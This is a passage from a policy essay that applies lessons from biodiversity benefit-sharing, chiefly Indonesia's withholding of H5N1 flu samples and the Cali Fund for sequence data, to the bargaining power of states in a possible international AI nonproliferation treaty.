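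In an AI nonproliferation bargain, the state that promises not to build can build instead. The state that pays for the promise can accept the risk or try to prevent the building some other way. ABS is a better guide to bargaining power the more closely these options resemble those of a provider and a user.

### Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples

The clearest example of a provider's bargaining power is Indonesia's decision to stop sharing samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that governments feared would cause a human pandemic. Indonesia had more human cases than any other country. *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong 2018) reports 116 between July 2005 and December 2007, 81% of them fatal.

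For about half a century, countries had sent flu samples free to a network of laboratories run by the WHO. The laboratories analysed new strains, a WHO committee chose the most threatening ones, and companies made vaccines against them. As Garrett and Fidler explain in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007), manufacturers made 250 to 300 million doses in a typical year, and most recipients lived in developed countries.

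In 2005 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had the money for the antiviral drug Tamiflu but could not get it because rich countries with no human cases were stockpiling it. The next year a journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the network. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe 2010) reports that the WHO's own guidelines required the country of origin to consent before samples went outside the network. Companies then offered the new vaccines to Indonesia at commercial prices, which its government said it could not afford for more than 220 million people.

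In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples. It demanded a formal agreement recognising the viruses as Indonesian, and better access to vaccines for developing countries.

Other governments badly needed the virus samples Indonesia was withholding, because without them scientists could not properly track how the virus was changing or keep diagnostic tests and vaccines up to date. Western countries had no human cases to sample. The Indonesian strain was also more virulent than others, which made it the most desirable basis for a vaccine. Supari wrote in her book that she was happy to learn this, because it meant "bargaining power!" She withdrew the book's English translation in 2008, citing inaccuracies, but the remark fits what she did next.

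In February 2007 the WHO offered Indonesia a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari turned the offer down because she wanted countries to have a right to benefits rather than depend on charity. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) describes what followed. In March the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine-making capacity and a stockpile. In May the WHO's member states passed a non-binding resolution asking the director-general to establish an international vaccine stockpile, work out how to distribute pandemic vaccines fairly at affordable prices, and draft standard terms for sharing viruses.

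Indonesia sent some samples from two fatal cases in September 2007 without giving up its position, and the dispute was still unresolved in 2010. The PIP Framework followed in 2011. According to *Norm Conflicts in Global Health* (2020), it put benefit-sharing on an equal footing with virus-sharing.

Indonesia could have had vaccine for itself within three months, but it held out for a rule that would help every developing country. The 112 members of the Non-Aligned Movement supported its position, but no other country formally refused to share virus samples. Indonesia took the criticism, while the others stood to gain from the new rule without withholding anything.

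Fidler doubts that the Convention on Biological Diversity was meant to cover viruses like H5N1, which Indonesia had not cultivated and everyone wanted to eradicate. But he concludes that the legal arguments may have mattered less than Indonesia's possession of the samples, since governments that needed them had to bargain with Indonesia.

### Where a provider's leverage runs out

Supari's strategy as health minister worked only while Indonesia was the sole source of its strain, so a single leak could have ruined her position. Elbe notes that Supari wanted to evict a US Navy laboratory from the country because she suspected that samples were leaving through it. She also told Indonesian laboratories not to accept foreign donations, in case donors asked for something in return.

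The virus was also spreading. Garrett and Fidler report that H5N1 had caused outbreaks in 17 countries by the end of 2005 and had circulated in 60 by September 2007. Indonesia kept some leverage because its strain was unusual and it had many human cases, but a provider with an ordinary strain would have had much less.

Brazil lost its leverage in this way during the Zika epidemic. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazil's ABS laws impeded foreign access to Zika samples and data in 2016. Then the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, where American government scientists could easily collect it without having to negotiate with Brazil.

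A provider also has no bargaining power over material that has already left the country. The Australian company was working from a strain that Indonesia had shared before it stopped sharing, and the refusal could not bring that strain back. Similarly, if a foreign botanic garden has grown the tree since before the Convention existed, the drug company can usually ask the garden for a sample instead of the bark provider.

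Leverage also depends on how frightened the buyers are. Elbe argues that H5N1 samples became so valuable because governments had come to treat the virus as a threat to national security. By 2009 their attention had moved to another flu virus, H1N1. A state that sells forbearance would have the same problem, since its promise is worth more after an AI disaster than in a year without one.

### Applying the test to AI

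Indonesia could carry out its threat immediately and at very little cost by no longer sending virus samples. A state that threatens to build dangerous AI would have to spend a great deal of money over several years to carry out its threat, and the other side will question whether it can.

Most states cannot do so at the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75% of global AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. For October 2025, it gives the United States 1,079,000 H100 equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips), China 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 79,000 combined. The United States therefore had nearly fourteen times as much as the rest of the G7. The percentages are uncertain because they come from a count of AI supercomputers by Epoch AI, a research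 organisation, that covers only part of the world's capacity.

No newer breakdown by country appears to be public, but spending since then does not suggest the gap is closing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American companies were expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and the hope that private investors would add €20 billion or more.

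The cost of keeping up is also rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the computing cluster behind it will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

But a treaty might forbid a fixed level of capability, and MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, warns that better chips and algorithms shrink the cluster needed for dangerous work. Over time, fewer states may be able to compete at the frontier while more become able to reach a fixed level some way behind it. A state's bargaining power therefore depends partly on which level the treaty forbids.

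States fall into roughly four classes, though some belong to more than one.

| Class | Examples | What it could threaten | What it could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | To keep racing, or to cut off models and chips | Its own restraint, and access to its technology |
| Near-frontier states | France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, United Arab Emirates | To build dangerous systems, alone or together | A halt to existing programmes |
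| Holders of chip supply chains | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | To withhold chips, memory or machines | Help in enforcing limits on everyone |
| The rest | Most countries | To stay out, or to host projects that others forbid | A signature, inspections, a market |

The United States and China, the two frontier developers, have the strongest position. Each can do without most other states' cooperation for some time, while those states depend on their chips and models. In June 2026, for instance, a US government directive led Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend two of its models for all users until the restriction ended. The central AI bargain is between these two states because only they can offer each other comparable restraint.

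Near-frontier states have real AI programmes to give up. Brookings cites a South Korean government count of eight notable AI models from South Korea in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. But Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and France's Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware. A near-frontier state that used its programme to threaten the United States would therefore need American permission to buy the hardware for it.

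That dependence can greatly reduce the price a country can get for giving up its project. In the earlier example, Country P's national model was worth a net $150 million to its economy. If a frontier AI state can block the project by refusing to sell chips, and loses $40 million in sales by doing so, it has no reason to pay more than $40 million for a promise not to build the model. Country P can't insist on $150 million, because without the chips it has no project to give up. It may have to accept much less, unless it can buy chips elsewhere or adapt models that anyone can download.

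Those who control chip supply chains are in a position more like Indonesia's. According to MIRI, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two South Korean firms and one American firm dominate memory chips. A company that cannot buy from ASML has no other supplier for now, though China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain.

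These states have something specific that others need, so provider leverage carries over from ABS to them better than to any other class. But they have less freedom to use it than their monopoly suggests. US export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington can also restrict some Dutch and Japanese sales. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using their supplies to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

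The remaining states could not credibly threaten to build frontier AI, but some have other kinds of leverage. Tech Policy Press points out that India is the largest market open to the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. India could demand access on its own terms in return for letting those companies into its market. It would have this trade leverage even if it could never train a large model.

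### Why the poorest states have least to sell

ABS at least directs money to countries with unusual plants and animals, many of them poor. If a bargain instead pays countries to hold back from building AI, the money goes to those that could otherwise build it, and most of those are rich.

Suppose Country Q has a 20% chance of building a forbidden system within ten years and Country P has a 0.1% chance. Country Q's promise not to build one removes 200 times as much risk. A frontier AI state that spends its money only to reduce risk will pay Country Q and may ask Country P to sign for nothing. If Country P is the poorer of the two, the treaty widens the gap between them.

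ABS has a weaker version of this problem. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*, a study of low- and middle-income countries, finds that Brazil's economic strength and public investment in medicines help it negotiate benefits from a stronger position. A country that can turn its own samples into drugs has a better outside option than one that can only sell them. But a poor country with the only known sample of a virus still has something to sell, whereas a poor country with no data centres has almost no AI forbearance to offer.

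If an AI bargain is meant to share wealth, a negotiator who relies only on leverage will do badly for the states that need the money most, because they would have the least leverage. Payments to poorer states would need a separate justification, such as fairness or the value of having everyone take part.

### Starting a programme in order to be paid for stopping

If payment depends on the ability to build frontier AI, governments have a reason to acquire that ability. Suppose a treaty pays $5 million a year to states without an AI programme and $60 million a year to states that agree to halt one. A government with no interest in having a frontier model could spend $100 million on a data centre and a team of engineers, declare an ambition to build one, and then sign the treaty. It would recover the cost in less than two years.

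The incentive can work even on governments that are not this cynical. Many have good economic reasons to invest in AI, and the prospect of a payment would only tip the balance. Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized economies to develop frontier models together, say that such models would be valuable cards in future negotiations over AI. They mean influence in general, but a government could also accept payment to give up its models.

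A nuclear programme can win a country concessions, but it can also bring sanctions and sabotage. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil for North Korea, which promised to freeze the reactors that could supply plutonium for bombs. A country with no such reactors could not have got those terms. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea built nuclear weapons and came under heavy sanctions. MIRI also points to Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. A government that starts an AI programme to gain bargaining power is betting that the other side will offer concessions and not attack.

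A country that starts an AI programme to be paid for stopping it creates some of the risk that the treaty was meant to reduce. ABS does not create a comparable danger, because when a country improves its laboratories to negotiate better over genetic resources, the laboratories do no harm and may produce medicines.

Drafters could limit the incentive by setting each state's category as of a date before the talks began, so that later programmes earned nothing extra. This would be unfair to latecomers with honest plans and would freeze the advantage of states that invested early. Paying every state by population would remove the incentive altogether, but it would offer France or South Korea too little to persuade them to give up much. Either rule seems better than paying for the capability a state can show on the day it signs.

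### Middle powers bargaining together

A state with little leverage alone may have more in a group. The Bennett School (2026) notes that middle powers sit at different points in the AI supply chain and so have different sources of leverage. If states combined their control over Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and access to the European market, they could apply pressure that none of them could apply alone.

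One published proposal would turn this into a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence without needing the superpowers to agree first. Its premise is that middle powers cannot win an AI race or stop one on their own. The usual alternative is to ally with a superpower, hoping that it will respect its allies' independence once it dominates everyone else. This also depends on the superpower being able to control the AI it builds.

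Under the proposed agreement, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, members would impose penalties fixed in advance, starting with tighter export controls and escalating through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. For the most dangerous research, they could claim a right of self-defence, as if they faced an imminent armed attack. All members would act at once, so that a superpower could not retaliate against one of them alone.

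The treaty would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. These thresholds would keep early signatories from having to confront a superpower while the group was too small to matter. As more states joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow, until one superpower might find it worthwhile to join, which would put pressure on the others. The agreement would then connect to a verification system such as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

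Whether or not the drafters intended it, the population threshold would give populous countries power over whether the treaty came into force. The European Union and Japan together produce roughly a fifth of the world's output but have only about 7% of its people. Without China, the coalition would need India or a large number of other populous countries, many of them poor, to meet the threshold. Those countries could ask for benefits in return for joining.

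This coalition would try to worsen the superpowers' outside options until they preferred stopping to racing. This differs from both ABS and the payments considered so far, because the coalition would not be selling forbearance. Indonesia's refusal worked in a somewhat similar way, by making the existing system harder to maintain until other governments agreed to change it.

The proposal is weakest when a superpower believes superintelligence is near. The drafters concede that such a state may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of permanent dominance, and that economic isolation might then not be enough. They would fall back on the right of self-defence, but most members would be very reluctant to use it to attack a nuclear power's data centres.

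The other serious weakness is that a superpower can privately induce individual members to leave, by offering one a trade deal or threatening to withdraw its defence guarantee. One of the drafters agreed that the first version had not dealt with this problem and suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but these may also deter states from joining. The drafter accepted that the coalition would hold only if its members' leaders truly feared superintelligence, including the possibility that one superpower would control it.

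American diplomacy already makes separate groupings harder. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. A coalition that imposed export controls on the United States would conflict with American expectations.

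Forethought, a research group, draws the opposite lesson from the same interdependence. It argues that middle powers should use the fact that the United States needs them to beat China. This looks easier than seeking a halt, since it asks the United States only to accept help. But the leverage lasts only as long as the race does, so a state that relied on it would lose bargaining power if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop.

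### What small states can bring to an agreement

A state with no AI programme and no chip factories can best argue that its signature would make an agreement work better. MIRI gives several reasons. The parties have to monitor every non-member, which is costly. Firms or governments inside the agreement could secretly move forbidden research to a country outside it. AI researchers could also emigrate there, and because few people can advance the frontier, even a handful could make a difference.

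A small state has more bargaining power here than an ordinary bark provider does. Restraint has its full value only when every state holds back, so a promise from Country Q can't replace one that Country P refuses to give. The last few states to sign could therefore demand a lot in return.

The supplier can also easily pressure a small economy with export bans and sanctions. Without imported chips, a haven can offer researchers little more than office space. The holders of the chip supply chain therefore have a large influence over how much every small state's signature is worth, since a strict chip embargo makes the last holdout much less dangerous.

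Small states also confer legitimacy. If the United States and China wrote a ban alone, other governments would have less reason to inspect, extradite or report on their behalf. The Non-Aligned Movement's support helped turn one Indonesian minister's refusal into a demand from much of the developing world, even though the movement gave Indonesia no samples or money. Scher and colleagues expect to enlarge their Executive Council with states that have specific leverage over AI development, and most small states would not qualify. Small states could reasonably ask for a share of the seats in return for their support.

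Joining may also cost small states more than it appears. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity. It suggests that richer members share the costs, provide technical help and give poorer members access to supervised computing clusters. The United States and China would do much of the expensive early work, and small states could join once that was done. A small state that waits saves money but joins after the founders have written the rules.

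## Checking what can be withheld from outsiders

Indonesia had bargaining power because it could withhold its virus samples. Likewise, the supplier of a treaty's benefits needs to be able to withhold them from states that do not sign.

A bus ride is excludable because the driver can refuse passengers, but a sea wall protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to contribute. Information tends to start out excludable and then stop being so, because copying it is almost free and everyone who has a copy can supply it to others.

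A bargain that lasts for years also needs benefits that the supplier can stop if the recipient breaks its promise. A lump sum paid at signing is easy to withhold from outsiders, but the supplier can't threaten to withhold it from the recipient the following year. Threatening to stop a benefit has little effect if the recipient can get something nearly as good elsewhere.

### How sequences escaped the exchange

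If Country P refuses a permit, the drug company gets no bark from the country's forest. But suppose the company gets its permit, reads the tree's DNA and uploads the sequence to a public database, as scientific journals commonly require. A second company downloads the sequence, finds the genes that make the painkiller and puts them into yeast, which produces the compound in a tank. The second company has never handled the bark, asked for consent or signed a contract, so Country P could refuse every later application for bark without affecting that company.

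The main public collection of genetic sequences consists of three linked databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* reports that they receive 34 million downloads a year. Users can remain anonymous. Only 16% of the sequences name a country of origin, according to a 2024 study for the Convention on Biological Diversity that the article cites. A company that wanted to pay for using one of the others would often not know which country to pay.

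Country P could have put a clause in the bark contract forbidding publication. But the clause would bind only that company, and it would not stop a botanist in Country Q from publishing the sequence if the same tree grew there. Closing the databases would also do harm. Mondaq's *Who Gets To Use Digitized DNA?* points out that scientists who uploaded the sequences of new COVID-19 variants helped others develop vaccines and boosters quickly. And one of the three databases is in the United States, which is not a party to the Convention.

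Governments therefore gave up on controlling access to sequences. A separate agreement for each sequence would be impractical, as Licks Attorneys' *Digital Sequence Information, Benefit-sharing, And IP* (2026) explains, so the talks moved towards a multilateral approach that separates access from benefit-sharing. A company using DSI already has the data when someone asks it to pay, whereas the company in the bark contract had to accept the terms before it got the bark.

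### What the Cali Fund asks for and what it has received

The 2024 decision that created the Cali Fund sets a suggested contribution of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue for companies that benefit from DSI and exceed two of three size limits, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* notes that assets and sales are counted for the whole company, including products unrelated to DSI. At least half the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

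A company whose profit is 10% of its revenue owes the same under either rate. A company with a higher profit margin pays less if it chooses the revenue rate, and large drug companies usually have higher margins. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*, summarising a report in The Guardian, cites an estimate by Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results. One percent of their combined profits of about $161 billion would have been $1.6 billion, more than twice as much.

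But no company has to pay. The fund's designers said it could raise $1 billion a year. A June 2026 study from the London School of Economics found 21,690 potential contributors, whose payments would total about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. Another estimate, which allows for uneven participation and different levels of DSI use, is $929 million.

The money received is about five orders of magnitude smaller. The fund's trustee defines a commitment as money promised in a signed agreement, whether or not it has been paid, and a deposit as cash received. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists both at $1,000 at the end of 2025, all from a British firm called TierraViva AI. The fund had also earned $7 in interest and paid $10 in fees.

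By October 2026, when the Convention's 17th conference of the parties (COP17) met in Yerevan, two more small companies had paid. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* lists $1,000 from TierraViva, $5,000 from Prozomix and $1,085 from E-BIOM, and reports that two other firms had pledged a further $3,571.

| Date | Paid in | Pledged but unpaid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
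| 31 December 2025 | $1,000 | None | UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office |
| During COP17, October 2026 | $7,085 | $3,571 | The Straits Times |
| 10 November 2026 | $10,588 | Not reported | Asianet Newsable |

The conservation group WWF gave a different figure, saying that the fund had "only $10,000 pledged" at the close of the conference, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*. This is about right as a total of payments and promises, since $7,085 and $3,571 make $10,656. It is therefore not all cash in the bank, and adding it to the $7,085 would count that money twice. The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding but does not mention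 the Cali Fund, so it can't be used to check WWF's figure. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) calls the fund "nearly empty".

The two outstanding pledges seem to have arrived soon afterwards, because by 10 November five small companies had paid in a total of $10,588. Bank charges or exchange rates might account for the missing $68. No major drug, seed or biotechnology company had paid anything. The fund had taken in about one dollar for every $94,000 its designers had hoped to raise in a single year.

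COP17 confirmed the suggested rates, according to the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, but left much of the rest for COP18, which Ecuador will host in 2028. Governments still have to decide which companies should pay, how databases will be accountable for the data they hold and how the fund will distribute its money. They also disagree about how to calculate contributions. A United Nations transcript of preparatory talks in August 2026 includes a proposal to base some payments on individual products or services. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026) reports that many developing countries at the same talks complained about a lack of transparency in how the mechanism had been set up.

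### Why companies have not paid

The companies' explanation is that the scheme is badly designed. The drug industry's international federation told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on mistaken assumptions about how companies use sequence data to find medicines. Firms also want safeguards on how the money will be spent, and they fear paying twice, since countries such as Brazil and India have their own ABS laws and may not accept a receipt from the Cali Fund.

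These complaints are reasonable, but the fund is young. Astrid Schomaker, who heads the Convention's secretariat, says in El Espectador's *COP17* that companies need time to get to know and trust the fund. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI says the small sum alone cannot show whether the mechanism has succeeded or failed.

However, a company with the same complaints about the bark contract would have had to resolve them or go without the bark, whereas it can keep downloading DSI indefinitely while it objects. Landry makes the related point that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. If one drug company pays $50 million and its rival pays nothing, both have the same data.

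Governments could still make companies pay without excluding them. For example, a country can tax the drug companies on its territory without knowing which sequences they used. According to Pakhi Das of the NGO Plant-for-the-Planet, no country has passed a law that gives companies an incentive to contribute, and none is discussing one.

Governments could also create a benefit that can be withheld and give it only to those who pay. Contributors to the Cali Fund receive a certificate, which is currently worth little. A group of countries that includes Britain, Chile and Germany wants a principle of "pay once, comply everywhere". If Brazil accepted the certificate as meeting its own ABS law, companies that had paid would not have to meet that law's obligations separately, but other companies still would. The data would remain free, but only contributors would get the legal protection. Negotiators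 of the PABS annex face a similar problem in their dispute over whether people may use pathogen data anonymously.

### Hosted access to AI models

Hosted access is much easier to withhold than a DNA sequence, because every request from Country P has to pass through the supplier's computers. If the other parties detected that Country P had broken its promise not to train a forbidden system, the supplier could end its access the same day.

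The exclusion is not perfect. A firm in a member state could resell its access to customers in a state that had refused to sign. A user can also collect many of the model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, and that copy keeps working after the account is closed. But a supplier can watch for both, and neither gives an outsider the whole model. Suppliers can therefore enforce conditions on hosted access, provided the recipient has no other good supplier. O'Keefe warns that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. If the United States suspended Country P and a Chinese company began supplying it the next week, the only penalty would be having to change suppliers.

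A benefit that can be cut off is risky to depend on because somebody else decides when to cut it off. In the first year, Country P might use the hosted model to translate government forms, and could do without it. By the tenth year, its hospitals, tax office and schools might all run on it. The threat of losing access would then give Country P a much stronger reason to keep its promise, but others could also use that threat to press it much harder over fishing rights or a vote at the United Nations.

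Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 shows that this can happen in practice. The suspension applied to all users, so a hospital in Country P that relied on one of those models would have lost service even if Country P had kept all its promises.

A treaty could reduce this risk by allowing suspension only after an independent body had found a breach, requiring several months' notice for hospitals and other essential services, and making the supplier pay compensation for any other interruption. Recipients would also want more than one supplier, so that no single government could cut them off. But that would weaken the condition unless all the suppliers agreed to suspend a state that had broken the rules. A sensible arrangement would have several suppliers compete in ordinary times and act together only after a finding of breach. The United States and China would both have to accept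 it, which would be hard to achieve.

### What the restricted releases of 2026 show

AI companies already give some customers fuller access to a model than others. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, and Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* that initial access to it was also restricted.

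The companies set these limits mainly for security reasons and without a treaty, but the limits show that a supplier can sort users into tiers without building a separate model for each. A bargain could use the same method. Every country might get the ordinary version, while signatories also got earlier access, larger allowances or extra functions.

Each of these has a weakness as an inducement. Early access loses its value once everyone else has access, and a lead of a few days would not persuade any government to give up an AI programme. Larger allowances matter mainly to heavy users, most of whom are in richer countries.

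Restricted functions are worth more because a state could not easily get them elsewhere. The strongest cyber tools, for example, could help it find holes in its own power grid before an attacker did. But the supplier restricts those functions because they are dangerous. A tool that finds holes in Country P's grid will also find them in Country Q's, so a supplier would probably offer it only to governments it already trusted, most of which would have signed anyway.

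### Weights, and how far open models trail

If Country P receives the weights instead of an account, it can run the model on its own machines, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. Country P is far less dependent because the supplier has lost that control. If Country P then breaks the agreement, the supplier can refuse to send the next version but cannot recall the one it sent. Transferring weights is therefore like paying a lump sum, except that the weights lose value as newer models appear, which gives Country P some reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

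Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including states that refused to sign, just as anyone can download a DNA sequence from a public database. Published weights also limit the benefits that suppliers can withhold, because any state can use the best free model instead.

In September 2026 the best open-weight models were some way behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, which combines its test results for AI models into an Intelligence Index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score, 58. The leading open-weight model was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reports Xiaomi's own figure of 46.3 for it, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44.

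The gap was therefore about 12 points, and the open model scored roughly four-fifths as much as the closed one. This gap changes with every release. On 7 September, before Claude Opus 5.5 came out, the leading closed models scored 53, less than seven points above Xiaomi's figure. Index points also do not convert neatly into months of delay or economic value. An open model might translate a ministry's forms as well as the best closed one and still be much worse at finding a flaw in the ministry's software.

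What matters to a negotiator is the difference in value to the recipient. Suppose, with invented figures, that free hosted access to the strongest model would be worth $100 million a year to Country P. The best open model would be worth $80 million, and Country P would have to spend $10 million a year on computers to run it:

$100 million − ($80 million − $10 million) = $30 million

The promise of access is worth $30 million as an inducement to Country P, and a frontier AI state that counted it as $100 million would overestimate how much it would sway Country P. If a better open model worth $95 million to Country P came out the next year, the inducement would fall to $15 million, even though the supplier would provide the same service at the same cost.

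A nonproliferation bargain can itself cause this. If the treaty forbids anyone to train models above a fixed level, the strongest permitted models stop improving, while developers of open models can keep going until they reach the same level. Hosted access would then save Country P only the $10 million it would otherwise spend on computers. If the treaty relied on access to keep its members, they would gradually have less reason to stay.

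The parties could prevent this by restricting the publication of strong weights as well. There are good safety reasons to do so, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. But many poorer countries depend on free models, and they would see a group of rich states take away something free and then offer a version of it on conditions. The restriction would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Stauffacher's proposal instead has governments pay for open models as public goods. The models could then not be offered on conditions, but help in adapting them and computers to run them on still could be.

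### Safety as a benefit that everyone receives

The main benefit of an AI nonproliferation bargain is a lower risk of disaster, which no supplier can withhold. If nine states stop dangerous projects, the tenth is safer too. As with the sea wall, each state is therefore tempted to leave the work to others.

Suppose each of ten states would lose $50 million a year by holding back. Each state that holds back reduces the expected damage to every one of the ten, itself included, by $10 million a year. If all ten sign an agreement to hold back, each gains $100 million in safety and loses $50 million, so it ends up $50 million ahead. But if Country Q stays out while the other nine sign, it gains $90 million in safety and loses nothing, which leaves it $40 million better off than if it had signed. If every state reasons like Country Q, nobody signs and each misses the $50 million gain.

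The other nine can persuade Country Q to join by offering benefits that are worth more than $40 million a year to it and that it would not get if it stayed out. Hosted access worth $30 million, as in the earlier example, would not be enough. They would have to add something else, such as computing time or better trade terms, or make it costly to stay out.

This arithmetic assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. With the most dangerous systems, one project may be enough to endanger everybody. In that case, a capable state that stays out of the bargain to build such a system destroys the safety it hoped to get from the others' restraint. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to hold back even if offered nothing in return, as long as the others held back too. Benefits that can be withheld from outsiders matter most for a government that can build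 the system but doubts the danger, because it sees little value in the safety and a large value in the project.

States that could not build the restricted AI systems anyway can stay out of the bargain and still benefit from the safety it provides. They do little direct harm by staying out, unless they become havens for projects that other states forbid.

### Which benefits can carry a condition

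The table applies these tests to the benefits in the AI proposals. The judgements are inferences from how each benefit works, because no AI agreement has tried them.

| Benefit | Can outsiders get it anyway? | Can the supplier stop it after a breach? | Can it carry a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to the strongest models | Partly, through resellers or a rival supplier | Yes, at once | Yes, while open models trail well behind |
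| Restricted functions, such as advanced cyber tools | Rarely | Yes, at once | Yes, but suppliers will offer them to few states |
| Computing time in a data centre abroad | Only from another owner | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Some, by smuggling | Only later deliveries | Mainly before delivery |
| Weights supplied privately | Only if they leak | Only later versions | Once, when the supplier hands them over |
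| Published weights | Yes | No | No |
| Help in adapting open models | Not from the same supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Money paid in instalments | No | Yes, for later instalments | Yes |
| Access to members' markets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower risk from other states' AI | Yes | No | No |

Payment in instalments is probably the best of these for a state that fears dependence, because a government that loses one year's payment keeps whatever it bought with the earlier ones. Hosted access and foreign computing time are better for a supplier that fears being cheated.

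A treaty can still include published weights and greater safety, and they may be why some governments want one. But drafters should not list them among the benefits a state loses by breaking the agreement, because no one could withhold them from that state.

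## Deciding what has to be verified

A supplier can threaten to withhold an instalment or cut off hosted access only if it can detect that the recipient has broken its promise. The ABS monitoring system traces a product back to its source, which is a different task from showing that nobody in a country has trained a forbidden model.

### Following the bark to the drug

The Nagoya Protocol has two ways to connect bark collected in Country P to a drug sold abroad. When Country P reports its permit to the Clearing-House, the permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance, which shows that the company obtained consent and agreed terms. The company's home country is also supposed to have at least one checkpoint, an authority that asks users what genetic resources they are working on and where they got them. Patent offices, research funders and drug regulators can serve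 as checkpoints.

If the company applies to sell its painkiller, the checkpoint can ask for the certificate and send Country P a notice, called a checkpoint communiqué, through the Clearing-House. Country P then knows that its bark has become a product and can ask for its royalty.

This chain is complete in few countries. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), prepared for the second review of the Protocol, 65 of the 142 member countries had a checkpoint by March 2026, up from 29 in 2018. Checkpoints in only 33 countries had received any information from users, and 15 countries had published a communiqué. Seventy-four countries require prior informed consent, but only 34 have published a certificate.

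Enforcement is just as limited. Nineteen countries reported dealing with non-compliance. Germany imposed fines in two cases and let the other users obtain their documents afterwards. It also had to drop some proceedings because provider countries did not answer when it asked whether their rules applied. The United Kingdom has screened 62,973 research projects with an automated tool and sent 12 advisory letters to organisations that had not complied.

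The Convention on Biological Diversity describes the level of identified non-compliance as very low. That could mean users obey the rules or that hardly anyone is checking. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because half the countries that require users to report to a checkpoint have received no reports.

Governments blame shortages of money and staff, and poor coordination between ministries. But incentives are also a problem, because a checkpoint collects evidence about companies in its own country for another country's benefit. If a German authority uncovers an unpaid royalty, the money goes to Country P.

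Country P itself has nothing further to prove, because it has already handed over the bark.

### Showing that nothing is happening

In an AI bargain, Country P would have to keep proving that it qualifies for payment. A frontier AI state that gives it $10 million a year for not building a system will want evidence that no hidden project exists, but Country P can't document something it hasn't done. An inspector who visits 50 buildings and finds no forbidden training can't rule out training elsewhere.

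The paying state at least has a strong reason to check, because a training run it misses could endanger it directly, whereas a government that misses an unpaid royalty loses nothing itself. If the paying state has also agreed to restraints, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, other countries will want to inspect it too.

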